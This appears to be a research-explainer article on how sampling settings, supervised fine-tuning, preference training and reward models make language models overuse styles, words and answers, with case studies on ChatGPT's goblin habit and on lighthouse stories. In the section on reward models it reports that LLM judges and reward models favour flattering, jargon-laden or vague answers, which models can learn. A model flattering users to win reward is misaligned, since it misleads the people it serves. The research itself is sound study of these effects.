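Nobody has established why the number of steps matters. Roos and colleagues suggest that a sampler taking few, large steps makes numerical errors early on, which push some pictures towards rare outcomes. Fresh noise might push pictures back towards common outcomes, because most paths lead to those and a random jump will usually land on such a path. But the evidence is mixed, since the number of steps had an effect in the small models only when the sampler added noise, whereas in Stable Diffusion it had an effect even when the sampler added none.

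### Running the test on images

Roos and colleagues argue that the distribution a model has learned is the one an exact solution of its denoising equations would give. A sampler approaches that solution by taking many small steps, so the closest setting to neutral is no guidance, many steps and no added noise. Guidance usually improves image quality, so unguided images may be harder to classify, and the labels need checking against human labels at each setting.

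*Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Rahman, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) starts each set of pictures from the same random noise at every guidance scale. Each picture then has a counterpart at the other scales, and a difference between the two comes from the guidance scale rather than the noise.

They also allow for the number of settings tried. Someone who tests many scales and reports the largest skew will tend to pick out a chance high. Their margin for the largest gap between the output and a fixed reference is

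√(ln(2K/α) / 2N)

where K is the number of scales, N is the number of pictures at each, and α is the accepted risk of error. With five scales, 500 pictures at each and a 5% risk, the margin is 7.3 points. The ordinary margin for a single share near 50% would be 4.4.

Testing one setting at a time can miss the effects of combining settings. In the small models, fresh noise and the number of steps each had little effect alone but a clear effect together, so an unexpected null result is a reason to vary two settings at once.

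### Skews that no temperature removes

Simulating a fair coin toss is a simple test of whether neutral sampling settings are enough to prevent the excess in text. In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to simulate one toss, 50 times in each of four languages, at a temperature of 1 and without written reasoning. In English, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the same side every time, GPT 5.1 chose one side 84% of the time, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so 70% of the time.

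The language of the prompt changed the results a great deal. GPT 5.1 split 54/46 in Chinese, and Gemini split 50/50 in Spanish but always gave the same side in Chinese. With 50 tosses the margin of error is about 14 points, so the near-even results are consistent with a fair coin, but the lopsided ones are not. The temperature was the same throughout, so it cannot explain why the same model gave near-even results in one language and lopsided results in another.

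Prompt wording has a similar effect. In *Flipping Against All Odds*, Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025) asked four models for a 0 or a 1 with a stated probability, covering every whole percentage from 0 to 100. When the prompt gave only the probability of a 1, Llama 3.1's share of ones differed from the stated probability by an average of 25 percentage points. When the prompt gave both probabilities, the average difference fell to 12 points. The best wording varied between models, and longer written reasoning before the answer didn't reliably help. Xiao and colleagues left the sampling settings at their defaults, as most users do, so their results don't show how much of the difference came from the settings and how much from the model.

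In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) separated the effect of sampling settings from that of the model itself. They asked GPT-4o, at a temperature of 1 and with no truncation, to pick an answer according to proportions stated in the prompt, and repeated each request 200 times. When told to answer A with 70% probability and B with 30%, it answered A all 200 times. When they swapped the probabilities, it answered B all 200 times. On six such targets, the model gave a single answer in over 94% of calls. Only one of the six asked for an even spread, over the numbers 1 to 5, and its most common answer made up 94.3% of the responses.

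A higher temperature would not have helped. On the 70/30 request, the model made A about 2.5 million times as likely as B, a gap of 14.75 between the natural logarithms of their probabilities. Sampling at temperature T divides this gap by T. At 2, the highest value OpenAI's interface allows, B would appear only once in about 1,600 answers. A true 70/30 split has a gap of ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85, so restoring it would take a temperature of 14.75/0.85, or about 17. At that temperature, a token with a log probability 30 below A's would be almost a fifth as likely as A, and with tens of thousands of tokens in the vocabulary, most answers would be gibberish.

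The gap was 6.5 when the prompt left out the proportions, so asking for a mixture made the model more certain of one answer. Yet GPT-4o had evidently taken in the request. When Jang and colleagues asked it to describe the distribution instead of drawing from it, it gave 70% and 30%. It could also write a list of 20 draws in roughly the right proportions, but the lists came out in nearly the same order each time, so the model was composing a suitable list and not drawing at random. (Asking for a list with probabilities can serve as a correction, with the random draw left to ordinary software.)

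Sampling settings also explain little of the mismatch on real survey questions. Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o answer as 100 invented respondents and compared the answers with those of people surveyed by the Pew Research Center. They measured the mismatch as total variation distance, the share of answers that would have to change for the two sets to match. On 13 questions, raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.5 reduced the distance only from 49.0% to 46.3%, and varying top-p between 0.5 and 1 made almost no difference. On the full set of 100 questions, asking for the population's distribution of answers in a single call reduced the distance from 46% to 22%.

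These experiments compare the output with a prompt's instructions or with survey results, not with training data, so they don't measure amplification. They show that a model's probabilities can be extremely concentrated before sampling begins, though the degree varies by model. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, GPT-4o gave 42 in 78% of calls and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave 47 every time, but the newer GPT-5.4 gave its most common answer only 11% of the time. On the 70/30 request, GPT-5.4 gave its top answer 77% of the time, close to the 70% target.

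The concentration grows during the later stages of training. Jang and colleagues tested the released versions of OLMo 2 on five stated targets. The average distance from the target was 24% for the base model, 32% after supervised fine-tuning, 41% after direct preference optimization and 44% after a final round of reinforcement learning. The base model saw three worked examples in its prompt and the later versions saw none, which might have accounted for some of the difference. To rule this out, the researchers used the same prompt throughout and gradually added the weight changes from supervised fine-tuning to the base model. The distance stayed flat for the first quarter of the change, then rose to 32% with the full change and 41% with 125% of it.

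## Testing whether preference training causes an overused style

If a style remains too common at neutral sampling settings, preference training is a plausible cause, because it rewards text that raters like, whether or not that text resembles the training data. But developers usually apply several kinds of training after pretraining, and any of them can change how a model writes. The most direct test is to compare how often the style appears in versions of one open model from before and after each stage.

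### What current models overuse

In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) measured constructions that slow readers down. They collected conversations, coding sessions and essays from nine recent models, including versions of Claude and GPT-5.6. All nine used rare word combinations more often than people did in similar kinds of writing. They also used more sentences in which a thing does what normally only a person or animal does, such as "The whole conversation is eating its own tail". In conversation, most of the models strung more nouns together and left out an optional "that" more often.

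The human texts were film subtitles, posts from a question-and-answer site and student essays, which only roughly match the models' writing. So Clark and colleagues also used software to translate each sentence into Japanese and back. If a construction became rarer, the same thing could have been said without it. Translation software tends to make any text plainer, but text from older Llama models and the base version of Olmo 3 changed little, so the software alone can't explain the larger changes in text from newer models.

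In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) counted the phrase "rather than" in research papers on language technology. The phrase appeared 0.13 times per 1,000 words in 2019 and 0.99 times in 2026. They also asked models to write papers from the titles and abstracts of 200 papers published in 2019. GPT-6-sol used the phrase 1.98 times per 1,000 words, compared with 0.11 in the originals. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, used it 0.08 times.

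The Economist compared its own journalism with versions that AI models wrote from summaries, using a corpus of 55,940 sentences. In the passage that the blogger Gruber (2026) quotes, the magazine reports that the AI prose differed from its own in vocabulary, punctuation, sentence structure and paragraph structure. The hallmarks were not the ones readers might expect, partly because software updates had changed the models' style.

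Someone who checks a 2026 model only for "delve", a word from an earlier period, could easily miss the model's current habits. According to Zamaraeva and colleagues, Kobak and colleagues examined more than 15 million biomedical abstracts and found that hundreds of style words became sharply more common in 2023 and 2024. Later work on other research papers found that some words associated with ChatGPT had become rarer again while others kept spreading.

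### An early test of human feedback

Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, tested whether human feedback caused the older habits. They gave the first halves of 9,853 biomedical abstracts from 2020 to two versions of Llama 3.2, the base model and one that had gone through all the later training, and asked each to continue them. "Underscore" rose from 4.3 uses per million words in the base model to 124.9 in the later version, and "nuanced" rose from 0.6 to 51.4. The size of the second increase is very uncertain, because 0.6 per million is about one use in the base model's 2.3 million words. The later version used 814 words significantly more often than the base model did, and 813 of those more often than the human authors had in the real second halves.

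The later version had gone through both supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization, so this comparison can't show which of them changed the vocabulary. Juzek and Ward therefore recruited 400 participants from countries in the Global South, where technology companies often hire raters, and asked them to choose between paired abstracts of similar length and content. One abstract in each pair contained many of the favoured words and the other contained few. The researchers excluded nearly half the participants, mostly for failing attention checks, which left 4,039 ratings. The remaining participants chose the abstract with more of the favoured words in 52.4% of these ratings, a small but statistically significant preference.

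The experiment didn't test "delve", because Juzek and Ward removed abstracts containing the most notorious AI words, which had already provoked a backlash. The model also wrote the two abstracts in each pair separately, so they may have differed in other ways that raters noticed.

### How a small preference becomes a strong habit

A 52.4% preference seems too weak to make a word like "underscore" 29 times as common. But preference training can magnify small differences a great deal. Reward models usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

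P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Solving for the difference gives ln(0.524/0.476) = 0.096, so a 52.4% preference corresponds to a reward advantage of about 0.1.

Reinforcement learning then searches for the model π that maximises

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π_ref is the reference model, the model before preference training. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(π/π_ref) over the new model's answers. It grows as the new model moves away from the reference model, and β sets how strongly training penalizes that movement.

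To find the best π, imagine shifting a tiny amount of probability ε from answer B to answer A. The average reward changes by ε(r_A − r_B). The penalty changes by εβ[ln(π(A)/π_ref(A)) − ln(π(B)/π_ref(B))]. At the optimum these two changes are equal, since otherwise a further shift in one direction would improve the total. Rearranging gives

π(A)/π(B) = π_ref(A)/π_ref(B) × exp((r_A − r_B)/β)

In other words, training multiplies the old odds of two answers by exp((difference in reward)/β).

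Suppose 1% of the reference model's answers use a certain style, and those answers receive 0.1 more reward than the rest. At β = 0.05 the multiplier is e² = 7.4, which raises the odds from 1:99 to 7.4:99 and the share to about 7%. At β = 0.02 the multiplier is e⁵ = 148, and the share rises to about 60%.

| β | No reward advantage | Advantage of 0.05 | Advantage of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 1.6% | 2.7% |
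| 0.05 | 1% | 2.7% | 7% |
| 0.02 | 1% | 11% | 60% |
| 0.01 | 1% | 60% | 99.6% |

Direct preference optimization aims at the same optimum.

The second column of the table shows that when two answers earn equal rewards, training leaves their odds unchanged whatever the value of β, so a 70/30 split stays at 70/30. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that weakening the penalty therefore doesn't help the rarer answer. If the rewards differ even slightly, a β of 0.001 leaves effectively one answer. GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that mode collapse, in which a model's outputs concentrate on a few answers when many would be acceptable, can happen when the training works exactly as designed.

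The formula describes where training with a penalty would end, and real training may stop earlier or use no penalty. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analysed training that only maximises the average reward. They found that the logarithm of the odds of A to B then grows at the rate

p_A × a_A − p_B × a_B

where p is an answer's current probability and a is its advantage, meaning its reward minus the current average. Suppose a model gives one right answer 42% of the time, another right answer 18% of the time and wrong answers the remaining 40%. Right answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, so the average reward is 0.6 and both right answers have an advantage of 0.4. The rate is 0.42 × 0.4 − 0.18 × 0.4 = 0.096, which is positive, so the split between the right answers starts to move beyond 70/30 although they earn the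 same reward. The drift slows as the wrong answers disappear, because both advantages shrink towards zero.

Clark and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to turn structured descriptions of events into sentences. With no penalty for diverging from the reference model and no reward for brevity, some runs ended up always choosing the shorter of two equivalent wordings and others never did, even though the runs differed only in their random seeds. An overused style can therefore arise during reinforcement learning even if nobody prefers it.

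Another training method, self-distillation, can increase the odds of common answers over equally correct but rarer ones, even when its objective is fully optimised. A copy of the model is given one correct answer as an example, and training moves the model's probabilities towards the copy's. Common answers are the most likely to be used as the example, which makes the copy more likely to produce similar answers. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, tested self-distillation on a toy problem with two equally rewarded groups of answers. The model converged on one group at every penalty strength, while ordinary reinforcement learning with a penalty kept both.

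### When raters prefer the familiar

The first mechanism needs raters to like a particular style. The second needs only typicality bias, the tendency of raters to prefer the more familiar of two equally good answers. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, model it by adding a term to the reward:

r = r_true + α log π_ref

Here r_true is the answer's real quality, and log π_ref measures how familiar the answer is, on the assumption that a base model gives higher probability to more typical text. The weight α says how much raters care about familiarity. Putting this reward into the formula for the optimum produces a factor exp(α log π_ref/β), which equals π_ref raised to the power α/β. The result is

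π ∝ π_ref^γ × exp(r_true/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

Among answers of equal quality, the trained model's probabilities are proportional to π_ref^γ. This has the same effect as sampling whole answers from the reference model at a temperature of 1/γ, except that training has built the change into the model.

To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings. The answers in each pair responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. The answer with the higher probability under a base model tended to get a higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 using probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 using those from GLM 4.5, each plus or minus 0.07. Part of this effect could reflect real differences in quality, because answers with equal correctness ratings may still differ in clarity or completeness.

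With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, γ is 6.7, and a 70/30 split becomes about 99.7/0.3. This figure is only illustrative, because the researchers fitted α to the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. If both answers are 100 tokens long, the equivalent weight on the whole answer's log-probability is 0.57/100 = 0.0057, so γ is only 1.057 and the 70/30 split becomes 71/29. But long answers often differ far more in total probability than 70 to 30, and then even a γ this close to 1 can have a large effect. If the log-probabilities of two answers differ by 50, a γ of 1.057 multiplies their odds by about 17.

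Typicality bias also can't explain every overused style. It favours outputs that already have a high probability under the reference model, so it could make a common plot nearly universal, but on its own it would make a rare phrase rarer. This makes it a poor explanation for "a testament to the", which is rare or absent in base models, and for the unusual word combinations that Clark and colleagues found. Explaining those requires a specific reward or a source in later training data.

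### What reward models favour

A reward model's scores can differ from people's preferences, and a model trained on those scores can learn the error. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested for this mismatch in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, using five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They used a language model to rewrite answers so that one feature was exaggerated and the rest stayed as similar as possible. Three people then judged each of 100 pairs of answers per feature, and the researchers compared the majority's choices with the scores from four open reward models.

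Averaged over all the features, the models' preferences differed from the majority's 39.4% of the time. For jargon and vagueness, they differed more than half the time, mostly because the models favored these features much more than people did. But both the models and people strongly preferred lists, and their preferences differed on only about 15% of pairs. If a chatbot uses too many lists, its reward model may have learned the raters' preferences correctly.

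People chose the flattering answers about 50% of the time, and the reward models favoured them about as often. General-purpose language models acting as judges, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose them 75% to 85% of the time. Developers often use such judges in place of human raters, so the choice of judge can affect how much a model learns to flatter.

Bharadwaj and colleagues then examined 2,500 examples from the four reward models' training data. Human raters chose the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when the other answer had none, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when the other had none. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, 54.4% corresponds to a reward advantage of ln(0.544/0.456) = 0.18. At β = 0.05, that advantage would raise a style from 1% of answers to about 26%.

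Such an imbalance can arise even if raters didn't like the jargon, because answers with technical terms may also have been more expert. A reward model trained on those choices can then learn to give the terms themselves high scores. The rewritten pairs support this explanation. When only the feature changed, it correlated slightly negatively with people's choices (−0.12 on average) but positively with the reward models' choices (+0.36).

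Reward models also differ in how much they favor longer answers. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) tested the reward models FsfairX and GRM on pairs of answers where the better one was known. FsfairX picked the better answer 95% of the time when it was the longer one and 78% when it was the shorter one. GRM scored 90% and 89% on the same pairs, so the pairs where the shorter answer was better can't simply have been harder to judge.

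Shinoda and colleagues also let FsfairX choose the preferred answers and trained Llama 3 on them by direct preference optimization. Llama's answers became 20% longer. When the researchers subtracted a penalty for length from FsfairX's scores and repeated the training, the answers became 4% shorter than before training. In Gemma 2, the same change cut the growth in length from 28% to 7%. This is strong evidence that preference training caused the longer answers, because the length changed when the researchers altered only the preference.

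For "rather than", the evidence is less direct. Zamaraeva and colleagues examined four open preference datasets, allowing for differences in length. In the two with human raters, an answer containing the phrase had 1.37 and 1.24 times the odds of being preferred. In the two with GPT-4-class judges, the figures were 1.09 and 0.99. They also used four reward models to score sentences from research papers, each with its original "rather than" clause and with another clause of about the same length. The original scored higher in 67% to 71% of cases. Since each sentence had only one replacement clause, the scores may reflect differences in content as well as form.

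### Comparing the stages of one model

If the preference data favors a style, preference training could have caused the model to overuse it. To find out whether it did, we need to compare versions of the same model from each stage of training.

1. Choose a model whose developer has released a base version, a supervised fine-tuned version and a preference-trained version.
2. Give every version the same prompts. Base models often ignore instructions, so the opening of a text to continue works better than a request.
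3. Use the same sampling settings throughout, and count the style per 1,000 words, since later versions may write longer answers.
4. Find the stage at which the rate rises, and look for the style in the data or rewards for that stage.

| Where the rate rises | Likely source | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| Already high in the base model | Pretraining data | The matched baseline |
| Supervised fine-tuning | The example answers | How often the examples use the style |
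| Preference training | Raters, judges or the reward model | Chosen against rejected answers, and scores for paired sentences |
| Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers | The scoring rules, a length limit or chance | Repeat runs with different seeds and rules |

Zamaraeva and colleagues ran this test on Tülu 3 8B, an open model, using the versions saved after supervised fine-tuning, after direct preference optimization and after a final round of reinforcement learning, but not the base model. Given the titles and abstracts of 45 papers from 2019, the three versions produced 3, 6 and 3 papers containing "rather than", respectively. Given those of 46 papers from 2026, they produced 11, 12 and 13. Neither later stage clearly made the phrase more common, although the Tülu 3 preference data slightly favours it.

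These numbers are small and come from one sample per paper, but they are still a reason not to infer a cause from preference data alone. Zamaraeva and colleagues suspect the habit comes from commercial developers' preference data and training goals. They can't check this because those developers don't release the model versions from each training stage.

The hard-to-read constructions may come from a different kind of training. Within the Olmo 3 family, Clark and colleagues found the smallest effects in the base model, larger ones in the Instruct version and the largest in the Think version, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. This pattern links the constructions to training for reasoning. It doesn't show that they build up stage by stage, because Instruct and Think are separate branches, and Instruct started from an early version of Think.

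Clark and colleagues doubt that human feedback is responsible, since raters tend to reward longer answers and many of these constructions save words. They suspect reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, where a correct answer earns the reward even if it is hard to read. In their experiment with the small Qwen model, they added a penalty for length. When they did not also penalize divergence from the reference model, the model in every run chose the shorter wording almost every time, leaving out "that" in over 98% of the sentences where the word was optional. When they did, the shift was more gradual.

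The habit also spread to uses of "that" the training had not covered, but to only one of four unrelated constructions. The experiment shows that pressure for brevity can change a model's grammar, but not that commercial developers applied such pressure or that it produced the other constructions.

### Which stage narrows a model's outputs

Preference training can also make answers more alike without favouring any one phrase. Researchers have disagreed about whether supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimization or the reward step causes this. In the OLMo 2 comparison described earlier, both supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization made the answers more concentrated.

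Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) found in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* that whether preference training causes an overused style depends on the training data. They tested 13 versions of Olmo 3 on 15 tasks, with 16 answers to each prompt, and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows the change in diversity at each training stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

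| Branch of Olmo 3 | Supervised fine-tuning | Direct preference optimization | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | None | None | −7 | 93% |

Think lost most of its diversity during supervised fine-tuning, on about 2.3 million examples that came from only two other models. Instruct started from that narrowed version, but its own examples came from more sources, and it recovered a median of 40% of the lost diversity. Supervised fine-tuning can therefore narrow or widen the range of a model's answers, depending on the examples.

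Direct preference optimization removed less diversity in Think than in Instruct, and the smaller amount left to remove in Think doesn't fully explain the difference. The training removed about a tenth of what remained in Think (4 of 38 points) and over a third in Instruct (23 of 62). The two branches also used different preference pairs. In the RL-Zero branch, reinforcement learning directly on the base model removed very little diversity, even though it, like reinforcement learning in the related Think branch, had no penalty for moving away from the starting model. A missing penalty therefore doesn't always lead to collapse.

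Some of the narrowing is desirable because it comes from removing wrong answers. To separate out this effect, Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity among correct answers alone. On an instruction-following test, 83% of the loss of diversity remained, so correct answers had become more alike. On a set of programming problems, only 38% remained, and the rest came from the removal of wrong answers.

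The trade-off is clearest in stories. Sixteen stories from the base model were equivalent to 6.9 distinct ones, while sixteen from the final Think or Instruct model were equivalent to about 2.6. Yet a language model acting as judge preferred the later models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. The vocabulary of Think's stories became more varied while their content became more similar, so counting distinct words would not have detected the narrowing. Similarly, a measure of meaning could fail to detect an overused phrase.

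The written reasoning before each answer did not cause the similarity between answers. When Karouzos and colleagues made Think answer without it, accuracy fell on many tasks, but the answers were almost as similar to each other as before, though stories became slightly more varied.

Later training doesn't always leave a model too narrow. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) compared four small instruction-tuned models with people using the collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt match. If people split 70/30 between two answers, their collision probability is 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. A model that splits 90/10 has a collision probability of 0.82, so its ratio to people is 0.82/0.58 = 1.41 and it is too narrow. A model that splits 50/50 has a ratio of 0.50/0.58 = 0.86, so it is too diverse.

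On survey questions, three of the four models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. On programming problems, where the researchers measured the similarity of whole programs, the ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so some models wrote more varied solutions than people did. A ratio of 1 doesn't guarantee the right proportions, because a model that reversed the human split from 70/30 to 30/70 would also score 1.

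### Similar answers from different companies' models

If several companies' models share a habit, they may have learned it from similar raters. They may also have learned it from the same web pages or from one another's outputs, as Olmo 3's training examples illustrate. Comparing the finished models can't show which of these causes is responsible, and it is uncertain how similar the models are.

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) made the best-known case that different models give strikingly similar answers to open-ended requests. It reported that the models' answers to its main example, the prompt "Write a metaphor involving time", fell into two groups. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined this example with several methods, including clustering the answers and labeling what each one compared time to. The results of every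 method contradicted the two-group description.

Schaeffer and colleagues also objected to the baseline. The original study compared the similarity of answers to one prompt with that of answers to unrelated prompts. Two metaphors about time will resemble each other more than a metaphor resembles a recipe, whether people or models write them. They attribute much of the reported similarity to this, although some of it remained in their analysis, and they leave open whether the hivemind is real. Comparing the models' answers with people's answers to the same prompts would be fairer.

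Claude and GPT models both use "rather than" far more than 2019 papers did, but Zamaraeva and colleagues found that the two use it differently. The researchers had a language model rate how favourably each sentence presented the two alternatives, on a scale from −2 to +2. In GPT-6-sol's papers, the preferred alternative scored 1.86 points higher than the rejected one. The gap was 1.22 in the 2019 papers and 0.81 in Claude's.

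## Tracing an overused word or story to its source in two real cases

In 2026, OpenAI investigated why ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins, and Hamilton and Mimno, at Cornell University, investigated why so many generated stories feature a lighthouse and a man called Elias. OpenAI could inspect its own rewards and training data, while the Cornell researchers relied on the public data of one open model.

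A full trace has six steps:

1. Establish that the word is overused. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) defines a tic as a recurring expression "only weakly tied to local communicative need", so a high count isn't enough. The comparison should be with writing of the same kind.
2. Find the models, versions, prompts or settings that produce the word most often.
3. Count the word in the training data for each stage, per million words.
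4. Compare the rewards for answers to the same prompt with and without the word.
5. Track the word's frequency during training, both where the reward applied and where it didn't.
6. Remove the suspected cause, train again and repeat the count.

Neither team has published a result for the last step.

### Goblins in ChatGPT

After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and the company began checking its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include those words in the check. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find the level alarming at the time, and its account doesn't give the absolute rates.

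The words became more common again with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI looked at where they appeared. Many were in responses to users who had selected "Nerdy", one of several personalities ChatGPT offered. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", so the number of mentions per response was about 78 times as high under Nerdy as elsewhere ((66.7/2.5)/(33.3/97.5)). A fashion for goblins on the internet would have affected ChatGPT's answers more evenly, so OpenAI ruled that out as the main cause.

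The concentration could still have come from the prompt alone. Nerdy added instructions to each conversation that told the model to be playful and to enjoy the strangeness of the world. Given such instructions, a model might mention goblins even if it had never been rewarded for doing so.

OpenAI therefore examined the rewards. It used Codex, its coding tool, to compare answers the model had produced during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that did not. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score answers containing either word higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets. Because the compared answers responded to the same tasks, differences in subject matter can't explain the result.

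The audit doesn't show that the reward favoured the words themselves. An answer with a goblin in it is probably more playful in other ways, and the reward may have been for that playfulness. A test using rewritten pairs like those of Bharadwaj and colleagues could distinguish the two explanations, but OpenAI reports no such test. Training would make goblins more common in either case, but if the reward was for playfulness, some other whimsical creature could become overused after goblins were removed from the data.

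### How the habit left the Nerdy personality

A reward that applied only under the Nerdy prompt doesn't explain the remaining third of the mentions. OpenAI tracked the words through training with and without the prompt and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion in each condition. For example, if the share of answers with a goblin rose from 1% to 4% with the prompt, it might have risen from 0.01% to 0.04% without it. Because the ratio between the conditions stays the same, the habit can spread everywhere while still looking specific to one personality.

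Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, tested when a habit spreads like this. They fine-tuned small open models on thousands of answers that all mentioned a goblin, using a different system prompt for each model. One of the prompts was the first line of OpenAI's Nerdy instructions. Models trained under a persona prompt mentioned goblins in 63.8% of answers under that prompt but only 0.4% under others.

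The result changed when the researchers first trained the model on goblins with no system prompt. After that round, the goblin rate under the other prompts was 46.4%. Further training under a persona prompt raised it to 68.0%, even though this second round didn't use those other prompts. So training under one persona can strengthen a habit under other prompts too, if the model's default behaviour already includes it. This may apply to ChatGPT, where mentions of goblins had been rising since GPT-5.1.

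The comparison with OpenAI's case is loose. The small models learned from examples, while OpenAI's reward acted through reinforcement learning. OpenAI also reported proportional growth, and even 0.4% could be a large proportional increase for a model that had almost never mentioned goblins.

The second route was the supervised fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, in which OpenAI found many examples with "goblin" or "gremlin". Developers often reuse a model's answers as examples for later training, so a model can learn to imitate a word that an earlier reward made common, even without that reward. OpenAI's search also found overuse of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Most mentions of frogs were legitimate, which shows that a word list can't replace reading the answers. OpenAI did not publish how often the words appeared in this data, so the size of its contribution is unknown.

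### The fix, and why GPT-5.5 still had the habit

OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and mentions from GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. The earlier figures imply a large drop. If the rate in Nerdy's 2.5% of responses had fallen to the ordinary rate, the example's three mentions per 1,000 responses would have fallen by about 66%, to 1.03 (1,000/975). Withdrawing the prompt could not affect the remaining mentions.

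OpenAI removed the reward that favoured the creatures from later training and filtered out data containing the words. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before the company found the cause. The model never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did, which is good evidence that the habit no longer depended on the prompt.

As a stopgap, OpenAI instructed GPT-5.5 in Codex not to mention the listed creatures, or other animals, unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request, as The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes it. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reports that before OpenAI explained the instruction, readers could see it in files the company had posted on GitHub, where it appeared twice in the same prompt. Such an instruction suppresses the words without changing the model's underlying tendency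 to produce them.

### Lighthouses and Elias

Hamilton and Mimno gave four models five plain requests, such as "Write a story", and repeated each request 1,000 times per model. Three of the models were small versions of Claude, Gemini and GPT, and the fourth was the 7-billion-parameter Think version of Olmo 3. The researchers used another language model to pick out names, places and professions from the stories, then applied a statistical cut-off that left the 11 most common words. At least one of the 11 appeared in 88.3% of the stories, and "lighthouse" alone appeared in 51.2%.

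The list includes ordinary words such as "mayor" and "baker", so there is no obvious figure for human writing to compare with the 88.3%. Rates per word are more informative. "Elias" occurs 2,428 times per million words in the generated stories, about 900 times as often as in 2,700 English novels published between 2007 and 2021, where the rate is 2.7. "Lighthouse" was about 550 times as common in the stories as in the novels, but "mayor" was only seven times as common. Imitation of published fiction therefore can't explain the overuse.

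Amateur fiction was the next possible source, because models train on a great deal of web text. In 272,600 stories posted to a Reddit forum for writing prompts, "Elias" occurred 1.25 times per million words, and "Elara", another name the models often use, occurred six times in total.

The researchers then used a classifier to separate fiction from other pages in Olmo 3's pretraining data. "Elias" occurred 4.0 times per million words in the pages it labelled as fiction. On a balanced test, the classifier caught 98% of fiction, but only 75% of the pages it labelled as fiction were correct, so it must have mislabelled about a third of the non-fiction. If only a tenth of web pages were fiction, just a quarter of the pages it selected would be fiction, and the true rate could be roughly four times as high, or 16 per million, which is still far too low to explain how often the name appears in the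 stories.

This left the data from the later stages of training, where Hamilton and Mimno found 78,958 stories. Only 3,053 of them (3.9%) contained any of the 11 words. The share was 3.0% in the supervised fine-tuning data, 8.0% in the preference pairs and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data. (The counts for the three stages add up to 3,010, slightly short of the total.)

### Comparing Olmo 3 with its own data

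The pooled rates can mislead because the models overuse different words. "Elias" occurs 10,752 times per million words in Gemini's stories but only 9.3 times in Claude's. "Mara" appears mostly in GPT's stories, at 10,718 per million, and "Elara" mostly in Olmo 3's. "Lighthouse" is common in all four models' stories, with the highest rate in Claude's. The training data is Olmo 3's, so the fair comparison is with Olmo 3's stories. The table gives the Cornell team's rates per million words and the ratio between the first two columns.

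| Word | Olmo 3's stories | Stories in its later training data | Fiction in its pretraining data | Output relative to later training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elara | 6,625 | 108 | 1.2 | 61 times |
| lighthouse | 1,959 | 10.1 | 4.6 | 194 times |
| Elias | 893 | 52.7 | 4.0 | 17 times |
| keeper | 714 | 10.0 | 14.7 | 71 times |
| Mara | 85 | 21.7 | 8.7 | 4 times |
| conductor | 0.9 | 7.5 | 5.7 | 0.1 times |

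The names and the lighthouse seem to have become overused at different stages. "Elara" was already 90 times as common in the later training stories as in pretraining fiction, so much of its rise took place in the data. "Lighthouse" was only about twice as common, and nearly all of its rise came between the data and Olmo 3's output. "Conductor" was rarer in Olmo 3's stories than in its data, so training did not make all 11 words more common.

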